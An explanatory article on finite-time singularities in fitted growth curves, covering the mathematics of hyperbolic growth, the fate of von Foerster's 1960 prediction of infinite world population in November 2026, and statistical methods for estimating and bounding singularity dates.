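# Finite-time singularities in fitted growth models: why fitted curves predict infinity on a date, and what the date is worth

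## What is a finite-time singularity, and which growth curves have one?

A finite-time singularity is a point at a finite date, called the singularity date and written t_c, where a quantity in a mathematical model or its growth rate becomes infinite. Physicists know many such points, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists examples from fluid flow, the formation of black holes, the breaking of materials and the motion of a spinning coin as it settles on a table. A finite-time singularity also appears when someone fits a certain type of curve to accelerating growth and extends the curve into the future. Researchers have done this with world population, world economic output, stock prices, slopes about to slide, and the abilities of AI systems.

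In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues gave the best-known date of this kind, Friday 13 November 2026, for an infinite world population. They apparently chose the day tongue in cheek, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language study of long-run growth. The population has not kept to the curve. Roodman notes that its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. An infinite population was impossible in any case, but it is less clear whether such a date carries any information about when a process will change course. Judging that requires knowing where the infinity comes from, and why some accelerating curves have one while others, which look much the same for decades, do not.

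### Four ways to grow from 100

If a quantity stands at 100 today and is growing at 2% a year, its future depends on how that percentage changes. In linear growth, the quantity gains 2 units every year, so the percentage falls. In exponential growth, the percentage stays at 2%. In double-exponential growth, the percentage itself grows exponentially, in this example by 2% a year. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so it is 4% when the quantity reaches 200 and 10% when it reaches 500.

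| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 150 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 341 | 500 |
| 49 | 198 | 266 | 528 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | 557 | infinite |
| 100 | 300 | 739 | about 59,500 | no meaningful value |
| 200 | 500 | 5,460 | about 2 × 10^25 | no meaningful value |

(The rates compound continuously, which is why the exponential column stands at 165 after 25 years and not at 164.)

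Halfway to the singularity, the last two columns differ by less than 5%. Twenty-five years later, the hyperbola is infinite while the other curve has reached 557. Nearly all of the hyperbola's growth comes at the very end, and a day before the end of year 50 it is at about 1.8 million. After the singularity, its formula gives negative values, which are meaningless for a population or an economy.

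The hyperbola and the double exponential are both superexponential, meaning that their percentage growth rate rises over time. Only the hyperbola has a singularity, because the double exponential eventually becomes extremely large but is still finite on every date.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call the two cases "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions. In Type I, the growth rate increases without limit but is finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate. The growth rate of output then rises exponentially, as in the double-exponential column. If machines also do all the research, so that advances in technology speed up further advances, the same model produces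 Type II.

Faster-than-exponential growth is easy to confuse with growth that reaches infinity in finite time, because the early evidence for them is the same. Suppose a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a curve need not reach infinity in finite time. If the rate keeps gaining ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

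### The growth law and its solution

Nearly all the singularity dates that people have fitted to data come from one equation or a close relative of it:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which the quantity x increases. On the right, a is a constant that scales that speed, and b is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b, so b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to x. With b = 1, doubling x doubles the growth rate. With b = ½, x has to quadruple to double it. With b = 0, the growth rate does not depend on x, so growth is exponential.

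When b is above 0, the equation is easier to solve by tracking 1/x^b instead of x. By the chain rule, 1/x^b changes at a rate of −b·x^(−b−1) times dx/dt. Substituting the growth law for dx/dt cancels the powers of x and leaves −a·b, a constant. So as x grows, 1/x^b falls in a straight line. It starts at 1/x₀^b, where x₀ is today's value, and falls by a·b every year.

A line that falls steadily reaches zero on some ordinary date, and when 1/x^b is zero, x is infinite. That date is t_c. At any earlier time t, the height of the line is a·b·(t_c − t), and turning this back into x gives

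x = K/(t_c − t)^(1/b)

where K is shorthand for (1/(a·b))^(1/b). Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the solution in essentially this form. For the hyperbola in the table b is 1 and K is 5,000, so x is simply 5,000 divided by the number of years left.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plots 1 divided by the population against time, which is the method for b = 1. If growth is hyperbolic, the points fall along a straight line that meets the time axis at the singularity date. An ordinary graph of the population shows only a steepening curve.

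The time left until t_c has a very short formula. The line starts at 1/x₀^b and falls by a·b a year, so it takes 1/(a·b·x₀^b) years to reach zero. But a·x₀^b is just today's growth rate, g. Therefore

time left = 1/(b·g)

with g as a fraction, so that 2% a year is 0.02. For b = 1 and 2% growth the time left is 50 years. With b = ½ it is 100 years, and with b = 2 it is 25. The constants a and K have dropped out, as have the units of x. Anyone who knows the current growth rate and believes a value of b can work out the date on the back of an envelope, and an error in either number passes straight through to the answer.

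Under the growth law, the growth rate g obeys its own equation, dg/dt = b·g², whatever the value of b. So g is always a simple hyperbola, 1/(b·(t_c − t)), even when x follows a more complicated one. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* concludes that the population level blows up because its growth rate does.

The date of the singularity comes from the starting value, and the growth law itself contains no date, so Johansen and Sornette call the singularity "movable". Suppose a plague in year 25 halves the hyperbolic population in the table from 200 to 100. The growth law stays the same, but the growth rate drops from 4% back to 2%, and the singularity moves from year 50 to year 75.

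### The same date from doubling times

One can get the result without calculus. Suppose that the next doubling of some quantity will take D years and that every doubling takes ρ times as long as the one before, with ρ less than 1. The total time for all the doublings is

S = D + ρD + ρ²D + ρ³D + …

Everything after the first term is ρ times the whole sum, so S = D + ρS, which gives S = D/(1 − ρ). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. In the hyperbolic column of the table, the doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, which add up to 50 years.

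The growth law produces such a series. Each time x doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^b and the time left is divided by 2^b, so each doubling takes less time than the last by the same factor. The doubling ratio ρ is therefore 2^(−b), which is a half for b = 1, about 0.71 for b = ½, and 0.93 for b = 0.1.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used this series in 1985 to model computers that design their own successors. In Ord's retelling, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machine researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. In the formula, D is 2 and ρ is ½.

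Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, use a similar case to explain why they think a bubble in asset prices must end. Their population starts with 2% growth, and its growth rate doubles every time the population does. It becomes infinite after 69.3 years, compared with 50 for the hyperbola in the table. Both calculations are correct, but Sornette and Cauwels hold the growth rate constant throughout each doubling and then raise it in one jump, while the hyperbola's growth rate rises continuously. Their first doubling therefore takes 34.65 years instead of 25, and later doublings are also slower than the hyperbola's.

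Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity, as they do on the double exponential. In the table its doublings take 26.3 years, then 17.2, then 12.8, then 10.2, but the ratio of each to the last rises from 0.65 to 0.74 to 0.80 and approaches 1. Far along the curve the nth doubling takes about 50/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. (The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.)

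Ord gives the general test for growth laws of the form dx/dt = f(x), where f is any function that stays positive. The time x takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by f(x). The sum of these times from today's level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x). If the integral is finite, there is a singularity, and the integral is the time left until it.

The growth law passes this test for every b above 0. The functions x·log(x), which produces a double exponential, and x·log(x)·log(log(x)), which produces a triple exponential, both fail it, but x·(log x)² passes. A narrow range of laws therefore grows faster than exponentially without ever blowing up.

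The test covers every level of x up to infinity, but data cover only the levels a process has already reached, so they cannot settle whether a curve has a singularity unless one assumes a form for f. Yakovenko illustrates this with two modifications of exponential growth. Subtracting a term proportional to the square of the population gives the S-shaped logistic curve, on which growth slows to a halt as resources run short. Adding the term instead gives a curve that ends in a hyperbola with a singularity. While the population is small, data from either curve would look exponential.

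### The feedback behind b

Exponential growth already involves feedback, since more rabbits have more young. A positive b also requires each rabbit to breed faster because there are more rabbits. Von Foerster and his colleagues, as Roodman reports, showed the difference by imagining a population split into two groups that never meet. If the population was growing exponentially, the total grows just as before, because the members have no effect on one another's growth. But when the hyperbolic population in the table is split, each group of 50 grows at 1% instead of 2%, because the two groups no longer speed up each other's growth.

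Ideas are the usual candidate for what makes growth rates rise in human societies. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the same method of ploughing, so one discovery can raise everyone's output. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to bring each input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The economy can then invest four times as much, which adds four units to each input and takes it from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Output therefore grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and, by the same rule, 49 in the third.

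In this example, output is the square of the input stock, and the stock grows by the amount of output. If the process ran continuously, b would be 1 for the stock and ½ for output, and both would have the same singularity date. Here the process runs in whole generations, so it never reaches infinity, because a finite number of steps can add only a finite amount.

This kind of feedback can occur without ideas or even people. Sornette and Cauwels explain that when a fibre in a climbing rope snaps, the remaining fibres carry more load and snap sooner. In a market, rising prices attract buyers who imitate other buyers, and their purchases raise prices further.

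Other forces push b down. Researchers may find the easy discoveries first, and Aghion and colleagues doubt that AI would escape this, because better search does not add to the discoveries available. When b is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity rises. The quantity then grows as a power of time, for example as t² when b is −½ and in a straight line when b is −1. *When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2024) shows with three standard models of economic growth that these slower paths fill the entire range between exponential growth and stagnation.

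Growth is exponential only if b is exactly 0. If b is any higher, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and if it is any lower, the growth rate dwindles, which is why economists call b = 0 a knife-edge. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) objected to a whole family of theories because they depended on an exact equality of this type, constant returns to capital, which he judged a "very nonrobust" assumption. He was just as critical of growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman quotes his quip that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

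The knife-edge argument is mathematically correct but a weaker guide to the world. With 2% growth and b = 0.01, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and over a few centuries nobody could tell such a curve from an exponential. The boundary between curves with and without a singularity is also narrowest when only powers of x are allowed. Ord thinks x·log(x) is a plausible law in some cases, for instance if each researcher becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, and that law gives accelerating growth with no singularity. The historical record also contains long periods of nearly exponential growth. American output per head has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820. Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration, since standard models yield constant growth only when the modeller builds it in.

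### What else people call a singularity

When b is above 0, the quantity itself becomes infinite. Other equations have a singularity at which the quantity stays finite and only its growth rate becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette give the example dp/dt = p²/(1 − t·p), with p = 1 at the start. As t and p increase, their product approaches 1, so the denominator approaches zero and the growth rate goes to infinity. This happens at t = 0.368, where the curve becomes vertical although p has reached only 2.718. A model of this type implies that something must change at t_c, but not that anything becomes enormous first, so it is the more natural choice for a share price or the movement of a hillside.

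An infinity can also come from the measuring scale. Engineers often rate a machine by the mean time between its failures. If the machine improves until it never fails, that number becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it completes correctly only reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Early descriptions of black holes had such an infinity at the edge, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But it can turn exponential growth into a straight line. So whether growth counts as superexponential depends on the scale more often than whether it has a singularity does.

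The popular term "technological singularity" has a looser meaning. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 recollection of his colleague John von Neumann, described a conversation about how technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the word famous. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses. The loose sense is technological change so fast that its consequences are unpredictable. The sense he takes to be the core one is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. The third, very strict sense is the only one that requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity.

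Most of the well-known predictions therefore involve no infinity. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a true Type II explosion, but they read Kurzweil's date of about 2045 as a Type I event, in which growth is very fast but always finite. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the x·log(x) law partly because it avoids the vertical asymptote. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects the quantity in them to become infinite. A published "singularity date" may be the date when a fitted curve goes to infinity, or it may be the year in which the writer expects machines to transform human life.

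## What became of the population singularity predicted for November 2026?

The world's population was about 8.3 billion on Friday 13 November 2026, the date on which an equation published in 1960 had predicted it would become infinite. Yet for thirty years after publication, the equation's figures for world population were never more than about 12% off.

### An argument from cooperation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off along the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three engineers at the University of Illinois, argued in *Doomsday* that creatures able to communicate may be different, because they can form coalitions. If a coalition grows to include everyone, the population acts as a single player in a game against nature. Each additional member then makes the coalition more effective,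 hazards less deadly and living conditions better, so the growth rate rises with numbers. In the growth law, the feedback exponent b is then above 0. The engineers tentatively assumed that the effect was weak and estimated b from the data.

They tested the idea on humans, whose history offers the longest records of any communicating population. A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s, and they threw out any that seemed merely to repeat another. They then fitted the curve by least squares, which means choosing the parameters that make the squared gaps between curve and data add up to as little as possible. The result was

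population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.990

with a singularity date of 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years. The exponent, which they called k, had a margin of 0.009. Since k is 1/b, b is about 1.01, and the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The effect was therefore not weak at all: a population twice as large grows twice as fast. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

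The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so even an error-free fit could not have singled out Friday, November 13. The stated margin of error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying of the choice of day that "it was a joke".

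To show how reliable the curve was, von Foerster and his colleagues imagined earlier rulers who had their equation and the population figures of their own time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These numbers are margins of error, though some later papers treat them as the number of years between each ruler and the predicted date. That reading can't be right, because Charlemagne became emperor more than 1,200 years before 2026.

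The precision improves less as a share of the time left than it does in years. The margin is about a quarter of the time left for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. The engineers claimed a margin of about ten years for their own prediction, also about a seventh of the 67 years that remained. The imagined rulers also had an unfair advantage, because von Foerster and his colleagues chose the formula already knowing how population had grown in the later centuries.

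They presented the forecast as a modest step, only 4% beyond the last observation. That is roughly right when measured in years, but over the same step the predicted population rises from 3 billion to infinity.

Extended into the past, the curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a solitary "Adam" 200 billion years ago, although astronomers in von Foerster's day thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained this absurdity by saying that the further back one goes, the less sense it makes to assume that people could communicate. They accepted that the law stops applying somewhere in the past, but they were bolder about the near future. Technology had fed the growing population for a hundred generations, and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. They therefore predicted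 that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. With the land area they used, however, the equation gives one person per square metre only about eleven hours before the singularity.

### Three good decades

The table shows what the equation gives for the start of each year. The actual populations are rounded UN estimates.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population | Yearly growth rate from the equation |
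|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

Until the early 1990s, the equation gave figures below the real population. Umpleby had noticed by 1987, when he published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The curve overtook the real population at about that time.

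The equation requires the growth rate to rise with the population, but the actual rate peaked in 1968 at 2.1%, against 1.7% on the curve, and then fell as the population kept growing. Because the population had also started from a higher level (3.0 billion in 1960, against 2.8 billion on the curve), it stayed above the curve until about 1993. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was successful for 25 years after its central assumption had failed.

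The growth rate showed earlier that the prediction was failing. With b at 1.01, the time left is 1/(b·g), where g is the growth rate. The 1968 rate puts the singularity 47 years later, in 2015, which is earlier than the engineers' date of 2026. The 2020 rate was half as high and gives about 94 years, or roughly 2114, which is 99 years later than the estimate from the 1968 rate.

Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, to follow the 1960 curve, the population would have had to double about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

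The population grew more slowly than predicted because women had fewer children. The global average dropped from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of the UN's 2024 figures. Shendruk puts today's rate at roughly half that of 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that technology would keep up with the demand for food, but they wrongly assumed that a higher standard of living would always mean faster population growth. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." In the second half of the twentieth century, living standards rose while the growth rate fell.

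The essayist Scott Alexander argues that this change also "cancelled" an economic singularity, around 1960. For most of history, in his account, more people meant more discoveries, discoveries raised output, and the extra output fed more people. The world economy's doubling time kept shrinking, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. Then it stopped shrinking. Output kept rising, but families no longer used it to raise more children, some of whom would have become inventors. Machines replaced the missing labour but did not make discoveries. Alexander adds that AI could restore the feedback, since money would then directly buy machines that do research.

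The mechanism is plausible, and it explains why the two singularities should have disappeared together. The date of 1960 is less certain. Population growth continued to accelerate for most of that decade, and the graph Alexander relies on exaggerates the break. It plots doubling times against years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the last few decades take up a large part of the axis. Counting back from 2100 instead bunches the recent points together, and a straight line passes close to them. The same data could then suggest a later singularity rather than none.

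### Bending the curve into a peak

When a model produces an infinity, physicists often keep the model and alter it near the singularity. This is called regularisation, and it uses a limit or a delay to replace the infinity with a finite peak, plateau or slowdown. Yakovenko did this for world population, using data up to 2023.

On his plot of 1/N against time, where N is the population, the points from 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they veer upwards, away from the line. The equation of the line is

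1/N = (t_c − t)/C

where C is 263 billion person-years. To stop 1/N from reaching zero, Yakovenko replaces it with

1/N = √((t_c − t)² + w²)/C

where w is a number of years that he finds by fitting. A century before t_c, w makes little difference and the population follows the hyperbola. As t approaches t_c, the first term under the root vanishes and w remains. So 1/N reaches its lowest value, w/C, and the population reaches its highest, C/w. With w at 32 years, that is a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The name for such a bend, an "avoided crossing", comes from quantum physics, where two energy levels can approach each other and then turn away without meeting.

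Yakovenko suggests that the curve bends away from the hyperbola because the characteristic time of growth, 1 divided by the growth rate, would otherwise shrink towards zero, and he doubts that it can become much shorter than a human life. Its minimum on the bent curve is 2w, or 64 years, which fits this explanation well. But he proposed the explanation after obtaining the 64 years from the data, so the match is weak evidence for it.

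In the UN's figures, the population has already passed Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion, more than three years before his 2030 date for the peak. The UN's total was 8.2 billion in 2024, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), and around 8.3 billion by October 2026, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which run slightly lower and show 8.062 billion for 2023. From there, the population could add only 168 million people by 2030, or 24 million a year, without exceeding his peak. It has recently been adding about 70 million a year, and at that pace it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025 in the World Bank's series too.

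Demographers also expect a later and higher peak. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) has a central projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. In a paper of August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056 and think global fertility may fall below the replacement level in 2026 for the first time in history, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even their peak is 26 years later than Yakovenko's and nearly 800 million people higher.

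The forecasts differ even more about what happens after the peak. Yakovenko's curve falls about as fast as it rose, so he expects the population to drop to 5.8 billion by 2062, six years after Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak. He argues in advance that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, and expert opinion has been moving in his direction. But an error of a few decades is acceptable only if the question is in which century growth will end, and answering that doesn't require a date as exact as 2030.

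Part of the agreement between Yakovenko's 2030 and the original 2026 comes from the type of bend, so it supports the original calculation less than the more than sixty years of extra data might suggest. On the plot of 1/N, the bent curve always lies above the straight line. For the curve to fit the recent points, the line must pass below them, so it reaches zero early. Yakovenko found that lines ending in 2040 or 2050, dates that Johansen and Sornette had considered, fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well, but that no value of w made them fit the later points.

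The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a different departure from the hyperbola in 1996, in which the number of people added each year, rather than the population itself, peaks at t_c. The population then levels off and never declines. Kapitza first put t_c at around 2007 and later at 2000. Yakovenko rejects the model because his own straight line reaches zero in 2030. Both men started from the same hyperbola, which doesn't show what happens to a population once it stops following the curve.

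Yakovenko's longer data series also casts doubt on the story about Charlemagne. He finds that a single hyperbola does not fit two thousand years of population growth. From 10,000 BCE to about 1700, the population follows a slower accelerating curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Growth then switched to the faster hyperbola, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. If he is right, even with excellent data Elizabeth I could have missed the date by eleven centuries, ten times the margin that von Foerster and his colleagues allowed her. This comparison depends on the form of Yakovenko's earlier curve, which includes some ordinary exponential growth, and on uncertain estimates of ancient populations. Still, no ruler before 1700 could have predicted the later change of pace from the population figures of the time.

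### Warning, satire or forecast?

The approaching date revived an old disagreement about what von Foerster had meant by it. DeGeurin treats the date as a forecast and calls it "dead wrong". According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), Javier Birchenall took a similar line in *Science*, which had published the original paper, crediting the modelling and the early successes but recording the final failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that Birchenall missed the joke. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to assume a system will go on behaving as it has, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

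The original paper supports the second aim. Its subtitle makes the infinity conditional on the population growing as it had in the previous two millennia, and in 1960 Time magazine reported further conditions, including a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues thought it would be extremely hard to build. They mention suggestions then in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and emigration into space, though they regret that the travellers could get no permit to re-enter.

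The evidence that von Foerster was mocking extrapolation itself is thinner, and comes mainly from Rocha's memory of their conversations. In the paper, the engineers extrapolate without visible irony when they argue from a hundred generations of adequate technology to three more. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, didn't let on afterwards either. MacEachern, who studied his papers in the archives, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster "never broke character" and defended the article with spirit against critical letters. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a letter, learned at the last minute that its writer had been joking, and hurried to revise his reply. The papers also show how carefully he and his colleagues had worked on the comic effect. In an earlier version humanity was going to "choke" to death, which they changed to the funnier "be squeezed".

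A deadpan warning fits the evidence better than a sincere forecast or pure satire. In 1962 the three engineers published a reply in *Science* titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for what follows if certain assumptions hold, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. If the 2026 date was a projection, the engineers were not claiming that its assumptions would hold. But this does not defend the theory behind the curve, that people who cooperate and live better will multiply faster. That was a claim about how populations work, and it stopped being true within a decade.

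The paper's advice has held up better than its prediction. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that to stop growth, the world would have to cut its birth rate to about half, which meant families of slightly more than two children. Fertility has since fallen by roughly that much, although there is no worldwide "peoplo-stat", their name for a mechanism to control population. The population is still growing, partly because the large generations born earlier are having children.

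The paper does not say whether the authors had free choice or compulsion in mind, but an exchange of letters gives a hint. In November 1960 a woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was facing an unwanted pregnancy in middle age, wrote to von Foerster after reading about doomsday in *Time*. She argued that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. In his reply, which MacEachern found in the archive, von Foerster agreed with everything she had written and promised to use what little influence he had.

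## How is a singularity date estimated, and why does it move so much?

Researchers have calculated singularities in 1980, 2026, 2030 and 2052 from much the same history of world population. Each fitted curve passed close to most of the data behind it. The dates differ partly because of choices of data and method, but they differ so much because a slight change in the curve's shape over the past can move the date at which it reaches infinity by decades.

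### Fitting the curve

The simplest method is the straight-line plot that Yakovenko used for population, which plots 1/x against time if b is 1, or 1/x^b for any other value of b chosen in advance. Fitting the line by ordinary least-squares regression makes sense if the errors in 1/x are about the same size at every date, but for population they are not. Suppose historians know the population in the year 1000 (300 million) to within 10% and in the year 2000 (6 billion) to within 2%. With x in billions, 1/x is 3.33 ± 0.33 in 1000 and 0.167 ± 0.003 in 2000. The error for 1000 is a hundred times larger, yet ordinary regression gives both points equal weight.

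Nonlinear least squares works on x directly and can estimate b as well. A computer starts with guesses for K, b and t_c, then repeatedly adjusts all three to shrink the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The method assumes errors of equal size in x itself. An error of 60 million people is 20% of the population in the year 1000 but only 1% in the year 2000, so the recent figures almost entirely determine the curve. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) note in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, a paper on dating the ends of stock-market bubbles, that least squares finds the most likely parameters if the errors follow a normal distribution.

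Fitting the logarithm of x assumes equal percentage errors. That is usually more realistic for a quantity that has grown twentyfold, although the oldest estimates also tend to have the largest percentage errors. If the date is fixed in advance, the fit is again a straight line, because

log x = log K − (1/b)·log(t_c − t)

and the slope gives 1/b. Johansen and Sornette turned to this method because their direct fits were "highly degenerate": many different solutions had typical errors within a few percent of one another. They fixed t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and measured the slope for each. They called the results of this procedure "reliable and unique", but each result is unique only because the date was an input.

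A grid search does the same for a long list of candidate dates. For each one, the computer refits all the other parameters and records S, the sum of squared errors that remains. If the errors are independent, normal and equally spread, each date has a profile likelihood proportional to

S^(−n/2)

where n is the number of data points. Dividing by the highest value gives a relative likelihood, which is 1 at the best date. Dates that score above about 0.15 form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Johansen and Sornette had 18 population figures up to 1998. With 18 points, a date drops out of the interval only if its typical error is about 11% above the minimum, so differences of a few percent could not rule out any of their solutions.

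Even a profile likelihood can make the estimated date look too precise. Filimonov and colleagues explain that, for each candidate date, it treats the best-fitting values of the other parameters as if they were known exactly. With many parameters and little data, this understates the uncertainty in the date. They correct for this with the modified profile likelihood, which subtracts a penalty for estimating the other parameters.

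### Why small errors move the date so far

Under the growth law, the time left is 1/(b·g). If a quantity is growing at 10% a year and b is 0.4, the singularity is 25 years away. Raising b to 0.6 brings it about 8 years closer, to about 17 years away, but lowering b by the same amount, to 0.2, delays it by 25 years, to 50 years away. If b is 0.05, it is 200 years away. If the confidence interval for b includes 0, growth may be exponential and the date has no upper bound.

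The growth rate g is usually easier to measure than b. Estimating b requires knowing how the growth rate has changed, and noise hides those changes much more easily than it hides the rate. Each row of the table is a history that ends today at 100 with 10% growth.

| b | Time left | 20 years ago | 10 years ago | 5 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no singularity | 13.5 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| 0.2 | 50 years | 18.6 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
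| 0.4 | 25 years | 23.0 | 43.1 | 63.4 |
| 0.6 | 17 years | 26.9 | 45.7 | 64.6 |

Suppose two curves have the same level and growth rate today, but one reaches its singularity in 17 years and the other in 50. At the start of a five-year record, their values differ by only 4%. The curves are even harder to tell apart when fitted, because a fit also adjusts today's level and growth rate. At the start of a twenty-year record, the difference is 45%, so a long record helps a great deal, provided that b stayed the same throughout.

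One can also calculate b from two growth rates, by dividing the logarithm of their ratio by the logarithm of the ratio of the values of x at those times. If x doubled while its growth rate rose from 7.6% to 10%, b is 0.4. If the earlier growth rate were 8.7%, b would be 0.2, and if it were 6.6%, b would be 0.6. An error of about one percentage point in an old growth rate can therefore move the singularity from 25 years away to 50 or 17.

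### Dividing by a slope that might be zero

For the simple hyperbola, statisticians have worked out exactly how uncertain the date is. If the fitted line is

1/x = α − β·t

it reaches zero at t_c = α/β. The date is a ratio of two regression coefficients, the line's height at time 0 and the amount by which it falls each year. Suppose that time 0 is in the middle of the data, that the height there is 1, known almost exactly, and that the line falls by 0.02 a year. It then reaches zero after 50 years. If the 95% interval for β runs from 0.01 to 0.03, the date is between 33 and 100 years away. If it runs from 0.002 to 0.038, the range is 26 to 500 years.

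If the interval for β runs from −0.002 to 0.042, the line may be falling, flat or slightly rising. A flat line never meets the axis, and a rising one met it in the past. The data are therefore compatible with any date more than 24 years after time 0 or more than 500 years before it.

The statistician Edgar Fieller derived the exact interval for ratios in which both numbers have errors. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove his theorem geometrically and mention the point where a regression line crosses the axis as a typical use. For a singularity date, Fieller's rule keeps every date at which the height of the fitted line does not differ significantly from zero. Far into the future, the line's height and its margin of error both grow in proportion to time, so the rule excludes distant dates only if β differs significantly from zero. The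 interval is then finite, though usually longer on the late side. Otherwise, the set consists of two half-lines, as in the example, or of every date if the data are consistent with α and β both being zero. This last case hardly matters for population, because 1/x was clearly above zero in the middle of the record.

Fieller's 95% set contains the true ratio in exactly 95% of samples if the estimates of α and β are jointly normal, which they are when the errors in 1/x are normal. The theorem also takes the straight line for granted, so b must be known in advance. Once b is part of the fit, t_c is no longer a ratio of two coefficients, and a profile over t_c has to do the job. (With b fixed, the profile and Fieller's rule rank the dates in the same order.)

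Von Luxburg and Franz also point out that the estimated ratio has no mean. Denominators close to zero produce enormous ratios too often for one to exist. The average singularity date across simulated data sets therefore never settles down, however many simulations are added, although the median does.

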